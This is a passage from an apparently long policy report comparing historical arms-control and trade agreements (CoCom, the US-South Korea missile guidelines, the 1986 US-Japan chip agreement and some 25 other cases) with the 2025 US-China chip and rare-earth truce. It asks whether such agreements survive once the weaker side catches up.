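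The American rule on rented chips came a week later. The published truce terms did not forbid it, just as SALT I did not forbid multiple warheads, but China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction". *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes the China specialist Scott Kennedy, who expected bargaining over another extension to continue until the January deadline. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders met there on 19 November but did not settle the disputes over AI chips and export controls. In early December the truce was still in force, but the two sides had not agreed on what would follow it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Florida.

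In the earlier cases, one side usually led in the goods that mattered most. Here, the United States and China each lead in something the other needs, and each is trying to end its dependence. China is building its own chips. The Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to guarantee an American rare earth producer a minimum price for ten years. Whichever country succeeds first could bring back its own controls with less fear of retaliation. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it may be why neither government has asked for a long agreement. A truce of two months or a year doesn't require either side to promise how it will act once the balance has changed, but it also gives neither side a reason to stop preparing for further controls.

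### Do controls speed up catching up?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the controls would cost American companies a huge market and push China to become self-sufficient sooner. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* contrasts this with the argument that restricting chips limits China's ability to train the most advanced models by itself. Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but he may still be right. Chinese internet companies that once bought from Nvidia by choice now have to support domestic suppliers, whose products improve as more customers use them. On a small scale, the pipeline dispute similarly led the Soviet Union to push its own factories to build large compressor turbines.

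However, China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. It also kept restricting H200 imports after the United States allowed them. If controls were the main cause of substitution, relaxing them should have slowed it. Huang's supporters could answer that the relaxation came too late, since a supplier that has cut off its customers once may do so again. The timing doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how fast China would have moved without the controls.

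There is stronger evidence that export controls have slowed China in computing power than in AI itself. Chinese companies want more chips than they can get, and the American share of new computing power is rising. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to use slower and more wasteful methods to make advanced chips. Yet CSIS measures the American lead in AI models in months, so a large advantage in computing has not produced an equally large lead in models.

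Both claims can be true, because controls can lower a country's supply today while making its own industry grow faster. In a hypothetical case where controls halve a country's computing power now but raise its annual growth from 40% to 60%, the country would have less computing power for just over five years and more after that. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive can therefore accept Huang's prediction and still support the controls, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry about it.

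CoCom is a limited guide to whether China will catch up under export controls. The Soviet Union was still far behind in computers after forty years of controls, even though they should have given it a strong incentive to catch up. But its planned economy would have held it back anyway, and China has a large private technology industry and trades far more with the rest of the world than the Soviet Union did.

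The choice of time horizon also affects how useful controls are in a negotiation, including in proposals to tighten them first to win an AI agreement. A promise to relax a control is valuable only while the other side wants the goods. China's reluctance to take the H200 suggests that such a promise is already losing value for some chips.

### Coding CoCom and the truce

The Soviet Union never agreed to CoCom's limits, so the table's CoCom entry describes the agreement among the supplier countries. The truce has no final outcome yet because the two countries still depend on each other.

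| Agreement | Who led, and by what measure | What each side conceded | Did the gap close? | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949 to 1994: United States and its partners | United States, in technology and economic strength | The partners gave up sales; the United States gave aid and protection, and let them veto additions to the lists | Largely, by the early 1980s, in machine tools and many other industrial goods; not between the suppliers and the Soviet Union in computers | Revised by consent, with shorter lists and then the Wassenaar Arrangement; some companies cheated in secret | End of the Cold War, pressure from exporters, disagreement over the value of trade with the East |
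| Busan truce, 2025 | United States, in AI chips; China, in rare earths | The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and cut tariffs; China suspended its October 2025 controls and promised licences | No, though both are trying to close the gap that hurts them | Still in force; extended by consent to 10 January 2027 | Tariff disputes, court rulings, the two presidents' wish for good relations |

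## Korean missile limits and the US-Japan chip agreement

CoCom's members restricted what they sold to rivals, but in two other agreements the United States put limits on its own allies. South Korea promised in 1979 to limit the range of its ballistic missiles and their payload, the weight they can carry. Japan promised in 1986 to stop its companies selling chips too cheaply and to encourage them to buy more foreign ones. As the balance of capability shifted, the United States and Japan replaced the chip agreement with a much weaker one in 1996, and the United States and South Korea agreed to end the missile limits in 2021.

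### What South Korea gave and got

President Park Chung-hee ordered a secret missile programme in 1971 because he doubted that the United States would keep defending South Korea. His engineers copied an American air-defence missile, the Nike Hercules, and in 1978 successfully tested a version called the Baekgom that could strike ground targets. Park had also tried to start a nuclear weapons programme, and the Americans did not want him to have a missile that could carry a bomb.

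Under the 1979 guidelines, South Korea could not build a ballistic missile with a range above 180 kilometres or a payload above 500 kilograms. In return it could buy American missile components and technology. NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* traces the exchange to a 1972 arrangement that let South Korea copy the Nike Hercules missile within the same limits. Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* describes something closer to an order, in which the United States wrote to demand that South Korea stop developing missiles and the defence minister then "voluntarily" made the promise. The text of the guidelines was still secret when they ended, so outsiders cannot tell how far they were a bargain.

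A missile with a range of 180 kilometres could hit Pyongyang, about 150 kilometres from the border, but not the bases and weapons factories further north. The limit did South Korea little harm at first. Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) points out that in 1979 North Korea had not yet flight-tested its first Scud missile.

### From 180 kilometres to no limit

North Korea's progress did more to change the guidelines than any shift in the balance between South Korea and the United States. In the early 1990s the North began testing the Nodong, which could fly 1,000 kilometres. South Korea asked for looser limits in 1995, and the two allies held 20 rounds of talks over five years. The Americans feared that longer-range South Korean missiles would disrupt US missile negotiations with the North, according to Crisis Group's *The New South Korean Missile Guidelines and Future Prospects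 for Regional Stability* (2012). They also wanted to inspect South Korean missile factories and receive information before each stage of development.

In January 2001 the range limit rose to 300 kilometres. Wagner (2001), in *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*, links the figure to South Korea's wish to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. South Korea wanted the access to other members' civilian rocket technology that membership would bring. The United States would admit new members without nuclear weapons only if they gave up missiles above that threshold. President Kim Dae-jung had asked for a limit of 500 kilometres in 1999, but President Clinton had refused.

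In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled Yeonpyeong Island. President Lee Myung-bak then pressed for a much longer missile range, first asking for at least 1,000 kilometres. In October 2012 his government got 800, enough to reach all of North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *South Korea Extends Missile Range* (2012) reports that the White House called the change a "prudent, proportional, and specific response" to the North's missiles. It also quotes Leon Sigal, a Korea specialist, who thought the increase "exceedingly dangerous" given the military balance on the peninsula.

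The new guidelines let South Korea's missiles carry heavier payloads over shorter ranges. According to Asia Business Daily's *The First Ballistic Missile Secretly Developed by the U.S., ‘Baekgom’*, a missile could carry 500 kilograms for 800 kilometres, 1 tonne for 500 or 2 tonnes for 300. In 2017, after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, the allies dropped the payload limit. In July 2020 they removed restrictions on solid-fuel space rockets, which South Korea wanted for launching surveillance satellites cheaply. President Moon Jae-in announced the end of the remaining limits at a summit with President Biden on 21 May 2021.

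| Date | Limits on ballistic missiles | South Korean capability | North Korean threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km, 500 kg | Baekgom, tested to 180 km | No Scud flight tests yet |
| 2001 | 300 km, 500 kg | Hyunmoo-1, 180 km, in service since 1987 | Nodong, 1,000 km; a longer-range rocket fired over Japan in 1998 |
| 2012 | 800 km, 500 kg, or heavier payloads over shorter distances | Hyunmoo-2 ballistic missiles; cruise missiles with a range of 1,000 km | Nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009; the attacks of 2010 |
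| 2017 | 800 km, any payload | Hyunmoo-2C, 800 km, first tested in 2015 | Sixth nuclear test; first intercontinental missile tests |
| 2020 | 800 km, any payload; solid fuel free for space rockets | Hyunmoo-4 in testing, reportedly 2 tonnes over 800 km | A larger and better missile force |
| 2021 | None | As in 2020 | As in 2020 |

By 2020 the remaining range limit restrained South Korea less than it appeared to. A missile flies further with a lighter load, so a range limit means little without a payload limit. Carnegie calculates that the Hyunmoo-4 would become a medium-range missile, able to fly more than 1,000 kilometres, if it carried half its reported payload. Before the Americans agreed to it, South Korea had technically gained the range it asked for in 2012. The end of the guidelines also mattered for status. Kim (2021), in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*, reports that Chung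 Sye-kyun, who had stepped down as prime minister in April 2021, celebrated "complete missile sovereignty".

### Did South Korea cheat?

American inspectors examined the Hyunmoo-1 in 1990 and found that it complied, but evidence from 1999 raises doubts about South Korea's later compliance. That April, South Korea tested a missile that flew only 40 kilometres, but American analysts believed it could fly much further than 180 kilometres. In November, *The New York Times* reported that spy satellites had photographed a secret rocket motor test station and that South Korea was hiding plans for a 500-kilometre missile. South Korea replied that it had kept the United States fully informed, according to AFP (1999).

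Wagner notes that American officials also denied any violation, although the newspaper had quoted some who suspected one. Perhaps those speaking publicly wanted to protect the talks, which were then close to producing a higher limit. A short flight can't show a missile's maximum range, and neither government ever published details of the test. Questions came up again in 2011, when a South Korean magazine cited by NTI reported that the Hyunmoo-2B, in service since 2009, had a range of 500 kilometres. The limit was still 300.

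South Korea also worked around the limits. The range rules for ballistic missiles did not apply to cruise missiles, so it built some that could fly 1,000 kilometres or more. It turned to Russia for technology that the United States would not sell. South Korea had lent the Soviet Union $3 billion in 1991, and Russia paid back some of the debt in military equipment. A South Korean businessman later said he had won a contract to scrap Russian intercontinental missiles and had shipped several engines home. Crisis Group observes that the newer Hyunmoo missiles look like copies of Russian ones, though nobody has proved it.

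South Korea pressed hard against the missile guidelines and may well have broken them in 1999. The United States responded by asking for more access to the programme and then raising the limit.

### Price floors and a secret target

Japan was ahead of the United States in chips when it accepted the limits in the chip agreement. At the end of the 1970s, American companies had more than 60% of the world chip market and Japanese companies less than 30%. By the middle of 1985 each had about 45%, and Japan then took the lead. The reversal was even greater in DRAMs, the memory chips that computers use to hold data while they work. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry*, reports that the American share fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30% to 75%.

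American chipmakers accused Japanese companies of dumping (selling below a fair price) and of shutting them out of Japan. Irwin doubts much of the case. The one Japanese company that provided usable figures had made a profit on the chips, and the American industry could not name a current Japanese law that kept its products out. But the Commerce Department had found dumping and was about to impose heavy duties. Japan settled on 30 July 1986, hours before the deadline, and the United States suspended its trade cases in return.

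Under the first part of the agreement, the Commerce Department used each Japanese company's cost data to set a minimum price for its US sales every quarter. Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries, but the text did not clearly oblige it to raise them. The second part was a secret side letter in which Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and said it considered that this "can be realized". The United States treated these words as a commitment, but Japan denied having guaranteed anything.

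The price rules caused trouble at once. The first minimums relied on old cost data, and by late September a common memory chip cost almost twice as much in America, while chips stayed cheap in Asia. Stories spread of smugglers driving chips across the border from Canada and Mexico. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip could save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip.

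Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had little legal power to deliver what it had promised. It urged companies to produce less, which would push prices up, and it could delay their export licences, but the companies found ways to evade these measures. American intelligence caught the evasion by luring a Japanese company's sales agents into selling chips below the minimum price in Hong Kong. American officials then showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators.

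On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100% on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His officials said the tariffs on $135 million of these goods were for dumping in other countries, and those on the other $165 million were for slow progress towards the 20% target. The second charge was weak, because the agreement called only for "gradual and steady" improvement. A steady climb from 8.5% to 20% over five years would have reached about 9.6% after six months, and the actual figure was 9.0%. After the tariffs, Japanese companies obeyed MITI more readily. The United States lifted the dumping tariffs by November but kept the others until 1991.

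### Renewal and replacement

| Date | World chip market | Foreign share of Japan's market |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 agreement | Japan moving ahead, after each had about 45% in mid-1985 | 8.5% |
| 1987 tariffs | Japan ahead | 9.0% |
| 1991 renewal | Japan ahead; the American share was 35% in 1989 | 13.4% |
| 1996 replacement | United States ahead again | More than 29% |

The American share for 1989 comes from a 1991 hearing of the Senate Finance Committee.

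By 1991 the price rules had lost most of their American support. Memory chip prices had jumped in 1988, partly because of strong demand and partly because MITI's cuts had discouraged investment in new factories. Japanese producers made about $1.2 billion that year on one type of chip. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem, which bought large numbers of chips for their computers, formed a lobby against the agreement. The American government told the chipmakers and computer makers to settle their differences, and they agreed to drop the price floors but keep the 20% target.

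Japan accepted this in June 1991 and got the last tariffs removed. The renewed agreement stated the target openly but called it "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The foreign share reached 20.2% at the end of 1992, on schedule, then slipped to about 18% in mid-1993. Irwin attributes the rise to pressure from MITI, a bigger American presence in Japan and a weak Japanese economy. Johnson (1996), in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, attributes it to joint ventures between American and Japanese companies. He was campaigning against another renewal, and he concedes that the 1991 text encouraged such ventures.

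American companies had regained the world lead in chips by 1996, but not in memory chips. Most had left that business for good and had grown by making microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. The agreement was meant to restrain Japanese companies, but the high prices under it also helped South Korean companies enter the memory market, where Samsung overtook Toshiba as the largest producer.

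Japan argued in 1996 that the agreement had achieved its purpose and needed no renewal. The European Union, which had objected to it from the start, encouraged Japan's reluctance, according to European Voice (1996). On 2 August the two governments signed a three-year replacement, and the United States gave up having governments measure the foreign share of Japan's market, the Roanoke Times (1996) reported. The two countries' industry associations also set up a council to discuss market access and cooperation. European and South Korean associations joined its first meeting in 1997. The council's successor, the World Semiconductor Council (2026), held its thirtieth meeting in June, which a Chinese delegation attended despite American controls on chip exports to China.

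### Consent or dependence?

South Korea and Japan both relied on the United States for their defence, so they may have kept negotiating more because they were weak than because the agreements were good. South Korea's early record fits this explanation well. An American general would have commanded most of its forces in a war, and in the 1990s it waited five years for the United States to accept a missile range that North Korea had long exceeded.

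Dependence explains the later revisions less well. By 2012 South Korea had Russian technology, long-range cruise missiles and public support for abandoning the limits. A Crisis Group analyst judged that October that the United States could not have stopped South Korea. A month later, in Crisis Group's *South Korea’s New Missile Guidelines* (2012), the same analyst accepted that the United States could have, but "at a tremendous cost" to relations between the allies. On either view, the Americans gave way because South Korea now had an alternative. If dependence alone had kept the agreement in force, its terms should have stayed close to what the United States wanted.

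The American threats against Japan concerned trade. Irwin describes officials at the State Department and the National Security Council who were reluctant to punish Japan because it was an ally, so the alliance sometimes protected it. But Japan did not respond to the 1987 tariffs with its own, whereas China responded to American measures in 2025 by restricting rare earths. A country that relied less on American protection might have retaliated in 1987.

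What the United States stood to lose probably mattered as much as what its allies needed. The commitment problem is severe when the stronger side expects the weaker one to use its new power against it. South Korea's missiles were aimed at a common enemy, so with each increase in range the United States lost some influence over the spread of missiles but was no less safe. By 1991, many American companies wanted the chip price rules gone. Neither condition is likely to hold between rivals, though the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to move from unequal to equal missile ceilings.

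The design of the agreements had a smaller effect. Because the chip agreement had expiry dates, the two governments had to reconsider its terms in 1991 and 1996. The missile guidelines seem to have had no such dates, and their first revision took more than five years to negotiate. This is weak evidence that an AI agreement should have renewal clauses, because American talks with North Korea also delayed the revision. Vague wording in the 1986 chip agreement contributed to the tariffs, but it helped in 1991, when both governments wanted to avoid another fight.

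### Coding the two accords

Japan counts as the leader in the chip agreement because it was ahead in memory chips at signing, although the United States had more power to impose terms.

| Agreement | Who led, and by what measure | What each side conceded | Did the gap close? | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile guidelines, 1979: United States and South Korea | United States, in missile technology | South Korea limited range and payload; the United States supplied technology | Largely, in the ability to build the missiles covered, by about 2012; not in missile technology as a whole | Revised by consent in 2001, 2012, 2017 and 2020, then ended by consent in 2021; possibly broken in secret in 1999 | North Korean weapons, Russian technology, dependence on American protection |
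| Chip agreement, 1986: United States and Japan | Japan, in memory chips | Japan raised prices and promised to encourage foreign sales; the United States suspended its trade cases | Yes, in total chip sales, by 1996; not in memory chips | Revised by consent in 1991 and replaced by consent in 1996, after American tariffs in 1987 for alleged violations | Opposition from American computer makers, growth in microprocessors, South Korean competition, dependence on American markets and protection |

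## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The histories so far cover 25 agreements and failed proposals. A weaker side caught up with a rival and then broke an agreement in very few of them. More often, the parties kept the old terms or agreed on new ones. But most of the good outcomes were between friendly countries, and several of the bad ones had little to do with catching up.

### The cases side by side

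The table groups the cases by outcome. If an agreement had more than one outcome, its group depends on its state when the gap closed and on the next change after that. The last two rows are control cases, in which nobody had a secure lead at signing.

| Agreement or proposal | Who led | Main concession | Did the gap close? | Outcome | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922: Britain and United States | Britain, in ships | Britain accepted equality | Yes | Kept | British need for American goodwill |
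| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States, in warheads | Both capped launchers | Yes, in MIRVs | Kept | MIRVs left free |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | United States and Russia | All stopped testing | Yes, in weapon design | Kept informally | Pressure from other states |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: Germany and Japan | Five nuclear powers | Both renounced the bomb | Yes, in ability to build | Kept | American protection |
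| New START, 2010 | Neither | Equal warhead limits | Already closed | Kept to expiry, though Russia suspended inspections | War in Ukraine, China's arsenal |
| Atomic sharing with Britain, 1943 | United States | Britain paused its own programme | Yes, in bomb design | Broken openly by the leader, then revised by consent | Sputnik, NATO |
| CoCom, 1949 | United States | Partners gave up sales | Largely | Revised by consent | End of the Cold War |
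| Korean missile limits, 1979 | United States | South Korea limited range | Largely | Revised, then ended, by consent | North Korean weapons |
| Chip agreement, 1986 | Japan, in memory chips | Japan raised prices | Yes, in total sales | Revised by consent | American computer makers |
| Washington, 1922: United States and Japan | United States | Japan took 60% | No | Ended by notice | Naval faction, Manchuria |
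| Anglo-German agreement, 1935 | Britain | Germany took 35% | No | Ended by notice | Hitler |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States, in technology | Both gave up nationwide defences | No, it widened | Ended by notice | Missiles in smaller states |
| London, 1930: United States and Japan | United States | Japan took about 70% | In ships, not industry | Apparently broken in secret, then expired | American underbuilding |
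| Versailles naval limits, 1919 | The victors | Germany disarmed | No | Broken in secret | New regime, weak enforcement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: North Korea | Five nuclear powers | North Korea renounced the bomb | Yes, after it left | Broken in secret, then ended by notice | Loss of allies |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union | Both scrapped the class | Yes, through the treaty | Broken in secret, then ended by notice | China's missiles |
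| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States | Both renounced the weapons | Yes, through cheating | Broken in secret | Scientists' and generals' ambitions |
| Geneva cruiser talks, 1927 | Britain, in cruisers | Nothing | Not by then | Never concluded | Different needs for cruisers |
| Common upper limit, 1935–36 | United States and Britain | Nothing | No | Never concluded | Manchuria |
| Baruch and Gromyko plans, 1946 | United States | Nothing | Yes, by 1949 | Never concluded | Stalin's aims |
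| MIRV ban, 1970 | United States | Nothing | Yes, by 1974 | Never concluded | Pentagon opposition |
| Limited Test Ban: France and China | The three signatories | Nothing by France or China | Partly | Never concluded with either | Distrust of the signatories |
| Three-way nuclear limits, 2020–26 | United States and Russia | Nothing | No | Never concluded | Chinese doctrine |
| Biological compliance protocol, 1995–2001 | United States | Nothing | No | Never concluded | Fear for company secrets |
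| Busan truce, 2025 | United States in chips, China in rare earths | Both suspended new controls | No | In force | Tariff disputes |
| *Control:* Hague balloon declaration, 1899 | Nobody | All gave up bombing from balloons | No gap at signing | Kept to expiry | Balloons were poor weapons |
| *Control:* Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nobody securely | All gave up nuclear weapons in orbit | No secure lead at signing | In force | Missiles worked better |

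Excluding the controls, states kept five agreements, revised four by consent, ended three by notice and broke five in secret. They never concluded another seven, and the Busan truce is still running. No case counts as openly broken, but only because we classify atomic sharing by its 1958 revision rather than the American breach of 1946.

### What ended them

Seventeen of the agreements that states concluded have a clear outcome. The gap in the relevant capability closed in 13 of them. The parties kept five of these 13, revised four and secretly broke four. The gap stayed open in the remaining four agreements, and all of them collapsed.

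These 13 cases don't show that catching up protects a treaty. In four of them, catching up can't have caused what followed. The INF Treaty itself closed the gap by cutting both sides to zero, Soviet cheating closed the gap in biological weapons, North Korea tested a bomb only after leaving, and the parties to New START were level from the start. That leaves nine real tests. The parties kept or revised eight of these nine agreements, all but the London naval treaty, but six of the eight were between the United States and friendly countries. Only three of the nine involved rivals, far too few to give a success rate.

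The next table sorts the changes that ended, broke or rewrote agreements into main and contributing causes. This sorting is a judgement, and historians would dispute some of the entries.

| What changed | Main cause | Contributing cause |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard caught up | Atomic sharing in 1958, chip agreement | Korean missile limits, both naval treaties with Japan |
| A lead grew, or seemed about to | ABM Treaty | Washington treaty with Japan |
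| An outsider grew stronger | Korean missile limits | INF Treaty, ABM Treaty, refusal to prolong New START's limits |
| Politics inside one party | Washington treaty with Japan, both limits on Germany, Biological Weapons Convention | Atomic sharing in 1946, INF Treaty |

CoCom and North Korea don't fit well in any of these rows, because CoCom lost its target and North Korea lost its protectors. Where catching up was the main cause, allies negotiated a change. Among rivals, catching up contributed to a breakdown only in Japan's case, and Japan left partly because it expected to fall behind again.

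The commitment problem should be easier to find in the seven failed proposals, since a leader who expects a promise to be broken should refuse to sign. Only the Baruch and Gromyko plans clearly fit, because each side feared making its concessions first. France and China refused to let others freeze them in an inferior position. The United States turned down a serious MIRV ban and the biological protocol mainly to keep its own freedom or secrets. In 1936, the United States and Britain refused to grant Japan equality. The 1927 talks failed because Britain and the United States wanted different cruisers. More agreements seem to have been prevented by states' unwillingness to accept immediate limits than by their fear that the other side would break those limits later.

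Studies of other agreements between states have larger samples, and they do find that shifts in power matter. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to abandon their allies if their power or political institutions had changed since signing. Leeds and Savun (2007), in *Terminating Alliances*, found a similar pattern in alliances that members ended early. Werner (1999), in *The Precarious Nature of Peace*, found that peace settlements were more likely to fail after the balance of power between former enemies changed. Alliances are an imperfect comparison, because a state loses useful support when its ally weakens but faces less of a threat when its rival does.

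### Two agreements without a leader

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments considered a permanent ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. The American delegate William Crozier persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons were still too inaccurate to be useful, but that better aircraft might one day decide a battle and shorten a war.

The ban ran its term without a serious test. In 1907 a second conference renewed it until the end of a third, which never met. By then France and Germany had the best airships, and neither signed the renewal. Russia and Japan did not sign either, but Britain, which was behind, did. Italy, which also had not signed, bombed Ottoman forces in Libya from an aeroplane in 1911. The ban lasted only while nobody had an aircraft worth using, so the fact that no country led at the start was not enough to preserve it.

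The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted much longer. It bans states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It has no system for inspecting satellites, and a party can leave on a year's notice. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The United States decided this did not break the treaty. Both countries gave up little by keeping to the ban, because ordinary missiles were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit.

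That may be changing. In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon that could destroy satellites from orbit, though it had not deployed one. President Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space. In April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution by the United States and Japan that reaffirmed the ban on such weapons. The United States now relies on satellites far more than Russia does, so it would lose more from a weapon that destroyed them indiscriminately. If the accusation is correct, Russia gained a new reason to want a forbidden weapon because it fell behind in space decades after the treaty was signed.

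### Equal and unequal limits

Fifteen of the 17 concluded agreements set limits that can be classed as equal or unequal. The parties kept or revised three of the six with equal limits and four of the nine with unequal ones, so the two groups barely differ on that measure. They differ more in how long they lasted. Between rivals, the four numerical ratios that both sides had agreed to lasted from just under four years to just under fifteen. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, which all set equal limits, each lasted at least fifteen. However, states can usually agree on equal limits only when they are already close to equal, so the balance of power may partly explain why these agreements lasted longer.

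Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, studied 22 agreements on non-nuclear forces since the First World War. He scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based on how long it lasted and whether its parties went to war over the matter it covered. Thirteen succeeded fully, four failed and five fell in between.

Lippert then looked for combinations of conditions that went with success or failure. One that went with failure was a rivalry between great powers, a cap on national forces, no demilitarised area and no outside body with real authority to run the agreement. The London naval treaties, the Anglo-German agreement, the INF Treaty and the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons from 1990, all had this combination. On his scale, where complete failure is 1, these four average 0.75, and they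 account for 44% of the failure in the data.

A simpler comparison of his published scores gives a similar result. The eight agreements that combined great-power rivalry with national caps average 0.48 for success, and the other 14 average 0.81. Many of the successful ones demilitarised a particular place, such as Spitsbergen or the Åland Islands. A great power loses little by giving up an island, so success was probably easier to achieve in these cases. Lippert also found that three settlements with identical conditions had different outcomes. Those in Kosovo and Georgia held, but the 2015 Minsk agreement on Ukraine failed.

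*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) examines 29 European agreements in a chapter written with Jordan Becker. The stronger side accepted a relative loss in seven of them, including three in which it accepted parity. It never became the weaker side. Resources seem to matter, since the stronger side gave ground in five of the nine cases in which it was short of them, but in only two of the other 20. Lippert and Becker judged resources and outcomes from the historical record, so hindsight may have strengthened the pattern.

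The agreements with those concessions did not clearly last longer. Lippert lists two of the seven as still in force, compared with eight of the other 22. The three that established parity were the Washington naval treaty and the INF Treaty, which have ended, and the CFE Treaty, which is suspended. Britain and the United States never quarrelled over their equal shares, but Japan's notice to terminate the Washington treaty ended it for them too.

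### Consent and inspection

Of the 25 cases, only the Versailles limits were plainly imposed, so the cases can't show much about whether consent helps agreements last. Lippert gives the peace settlements after both world wars the same values on his four conditions, but scores the settlement after the first war at 0.4 and the one after the second at 1. He thinks the scores differ partly because the defeated countries lost their appetite for war. Terms that a victor dictates can therefore last, at least where the victor occupies the loser and the loser's politics change.

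Inspection has a mixed record as well. Inspectors caught North Korea's cheating but could not stop it, while the Soviet biological programme, which nobody inspected, stayed hidden for years. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013), a dissertation with the largest dataset on this question, covers 43 negotiations between 1945 and 2010. They produced 35 agreements, 12 of which were violated. Most of the violated agreements continued, so a breach usually does not mean that a treaty has ended.

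Parties violated one of the seven agreements (14%) that combined arms limits with measures such as inspections and data exchanges, and three of the 11 (27%) that only limited nuclear weapons. One more violation in the first group would have made its rate the higher of the two.

Nelson also scored each agreement from 0 to 7, giving one point for a broad scope and one for each of six kinds of measure, such as verification, warning systems and review conferences. Members were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored above 3. This finding is based on few withdrawals, and two later ones count against it. The United States has since left the INF and Open Skies treaties, both of which relied heavily on inspections or observation flights.

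*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021), a master's thesis comparing 29 agreements related to nuclear weapons, apparently found the opposite: agreements without verification were more likely to last over 24 years. Seventeen had no verification, including voluntary export-control groups that had operated for over four decades. These groups required much less of their members than a treaty between Washington and Moscow would, and rivals insist on inspection where cheating would give the other side an advantage. The thesis also did not measure compliance or account for agreements that were meant to expire, and some of the agreements were too recent to count as long-lived. Given these limits, its finding is not a good reason to drop inspections.

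### Fixed terms and continuing benefits

Every agreement in the table with a set expiry date (the London treaty, the Interim Agreement, New START, the chip agreement and the balloon declaration) lasted until that date. Agreements without an end date varied more, lasting from under four years for the Anglo-German ratio to more than fifty for the Biological Weapons Convention. States seem more willing to wait for a treaty to expire, if it will end soon, than to accept the political damage of leaving it. But a fixed term gives no protection after it ends, as the end of New START showed.

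States know that nuclear limits are harder to promise for ever. In Nelson's data, 20 of the 35 agreements were meant to be permanent, but only three of the 11 that dealt purely with nuclear weapons were. Most of those 11 had an expiry date or needed renewal.

Continuing benefits explain these cases better than any other factor. Germany and Japan kept American protection and access to civilian reactors, South Korea got missile technology, and CoCom's members got aid or security. All of them stayed in their agreements or negotiated changes. North Korea broke its promise as it lost outside support. Spaniel's model predicts this pattern.

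Nearly all the countries that received such benefits also depended on the United States for their defence, so the two explanations are hard to separate. After the United States stopped sharing the atomic knowledge it had promised in 1946, Britain built its own bomb, even though it still relied on American protection. This suggests that dependence alone does not keep a country from catching up, but prestige and doubts about American protection also drove the British programme, so this one case can't settle the matter.

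### How far to trust the pattern

The 25 cases in the table are not independent. Seven come from naval diplomacy between the wars, and several of those share a treaty, a government or a cause. Three of the four agreements that collapsed while the gap stayed open are in this group, so those collapses may reflect Japan and Germany in the 1930s more than arms control in general. The United States also took part in nearly every case, so the table offers little evidence about how a different leading country would behave.

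Some counts depend on how one classifies a few awkward cases. The parties kept or revised eight of the nine agreements that actually tested what happens when the weaker side catches up, but the count falls to seven if atomic sharing is treated as openly broken in 1946.

Agreements that nobody signed cause a larger problem. Nelson includes eight failed negotiations, while Lippert leaves out proposals because their final terms are unknowable. Neither can count the bargains that governments never proposed because they expected the other side to cheat. By Fearon's reasoning, this gap makes arms and technology agreements look more durable than they are.

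The states that do sign are also unusual. A leader may offer good terms because it already expects to decline, as Britain did in 1922, and would have offered less if it had expected to stay ahead. When the gap closes and such a treaty survives, the leader's early acceptance of decline may explain the treaty's survival better than its design does.

The people making these decisions did not know how the gap would develop, and General Groves, Henry Kissinger and Japan's naval planners all misjudged it. Historians can date parity to 1934 or 1974 because they know which ships and missiles came next. Even with hindsight, the date depends on the measure, since by 1934 Japan had nearly caught up in smaller warships but not in shipyards.

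## The United States and China: the AI gap and what has been agreed

Parity is even harder to date in AI than it was at sea, because there are no ships or warheads to count. Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. That year Trump and Xi met three times and agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits what either country may build.

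### Three months or eight?

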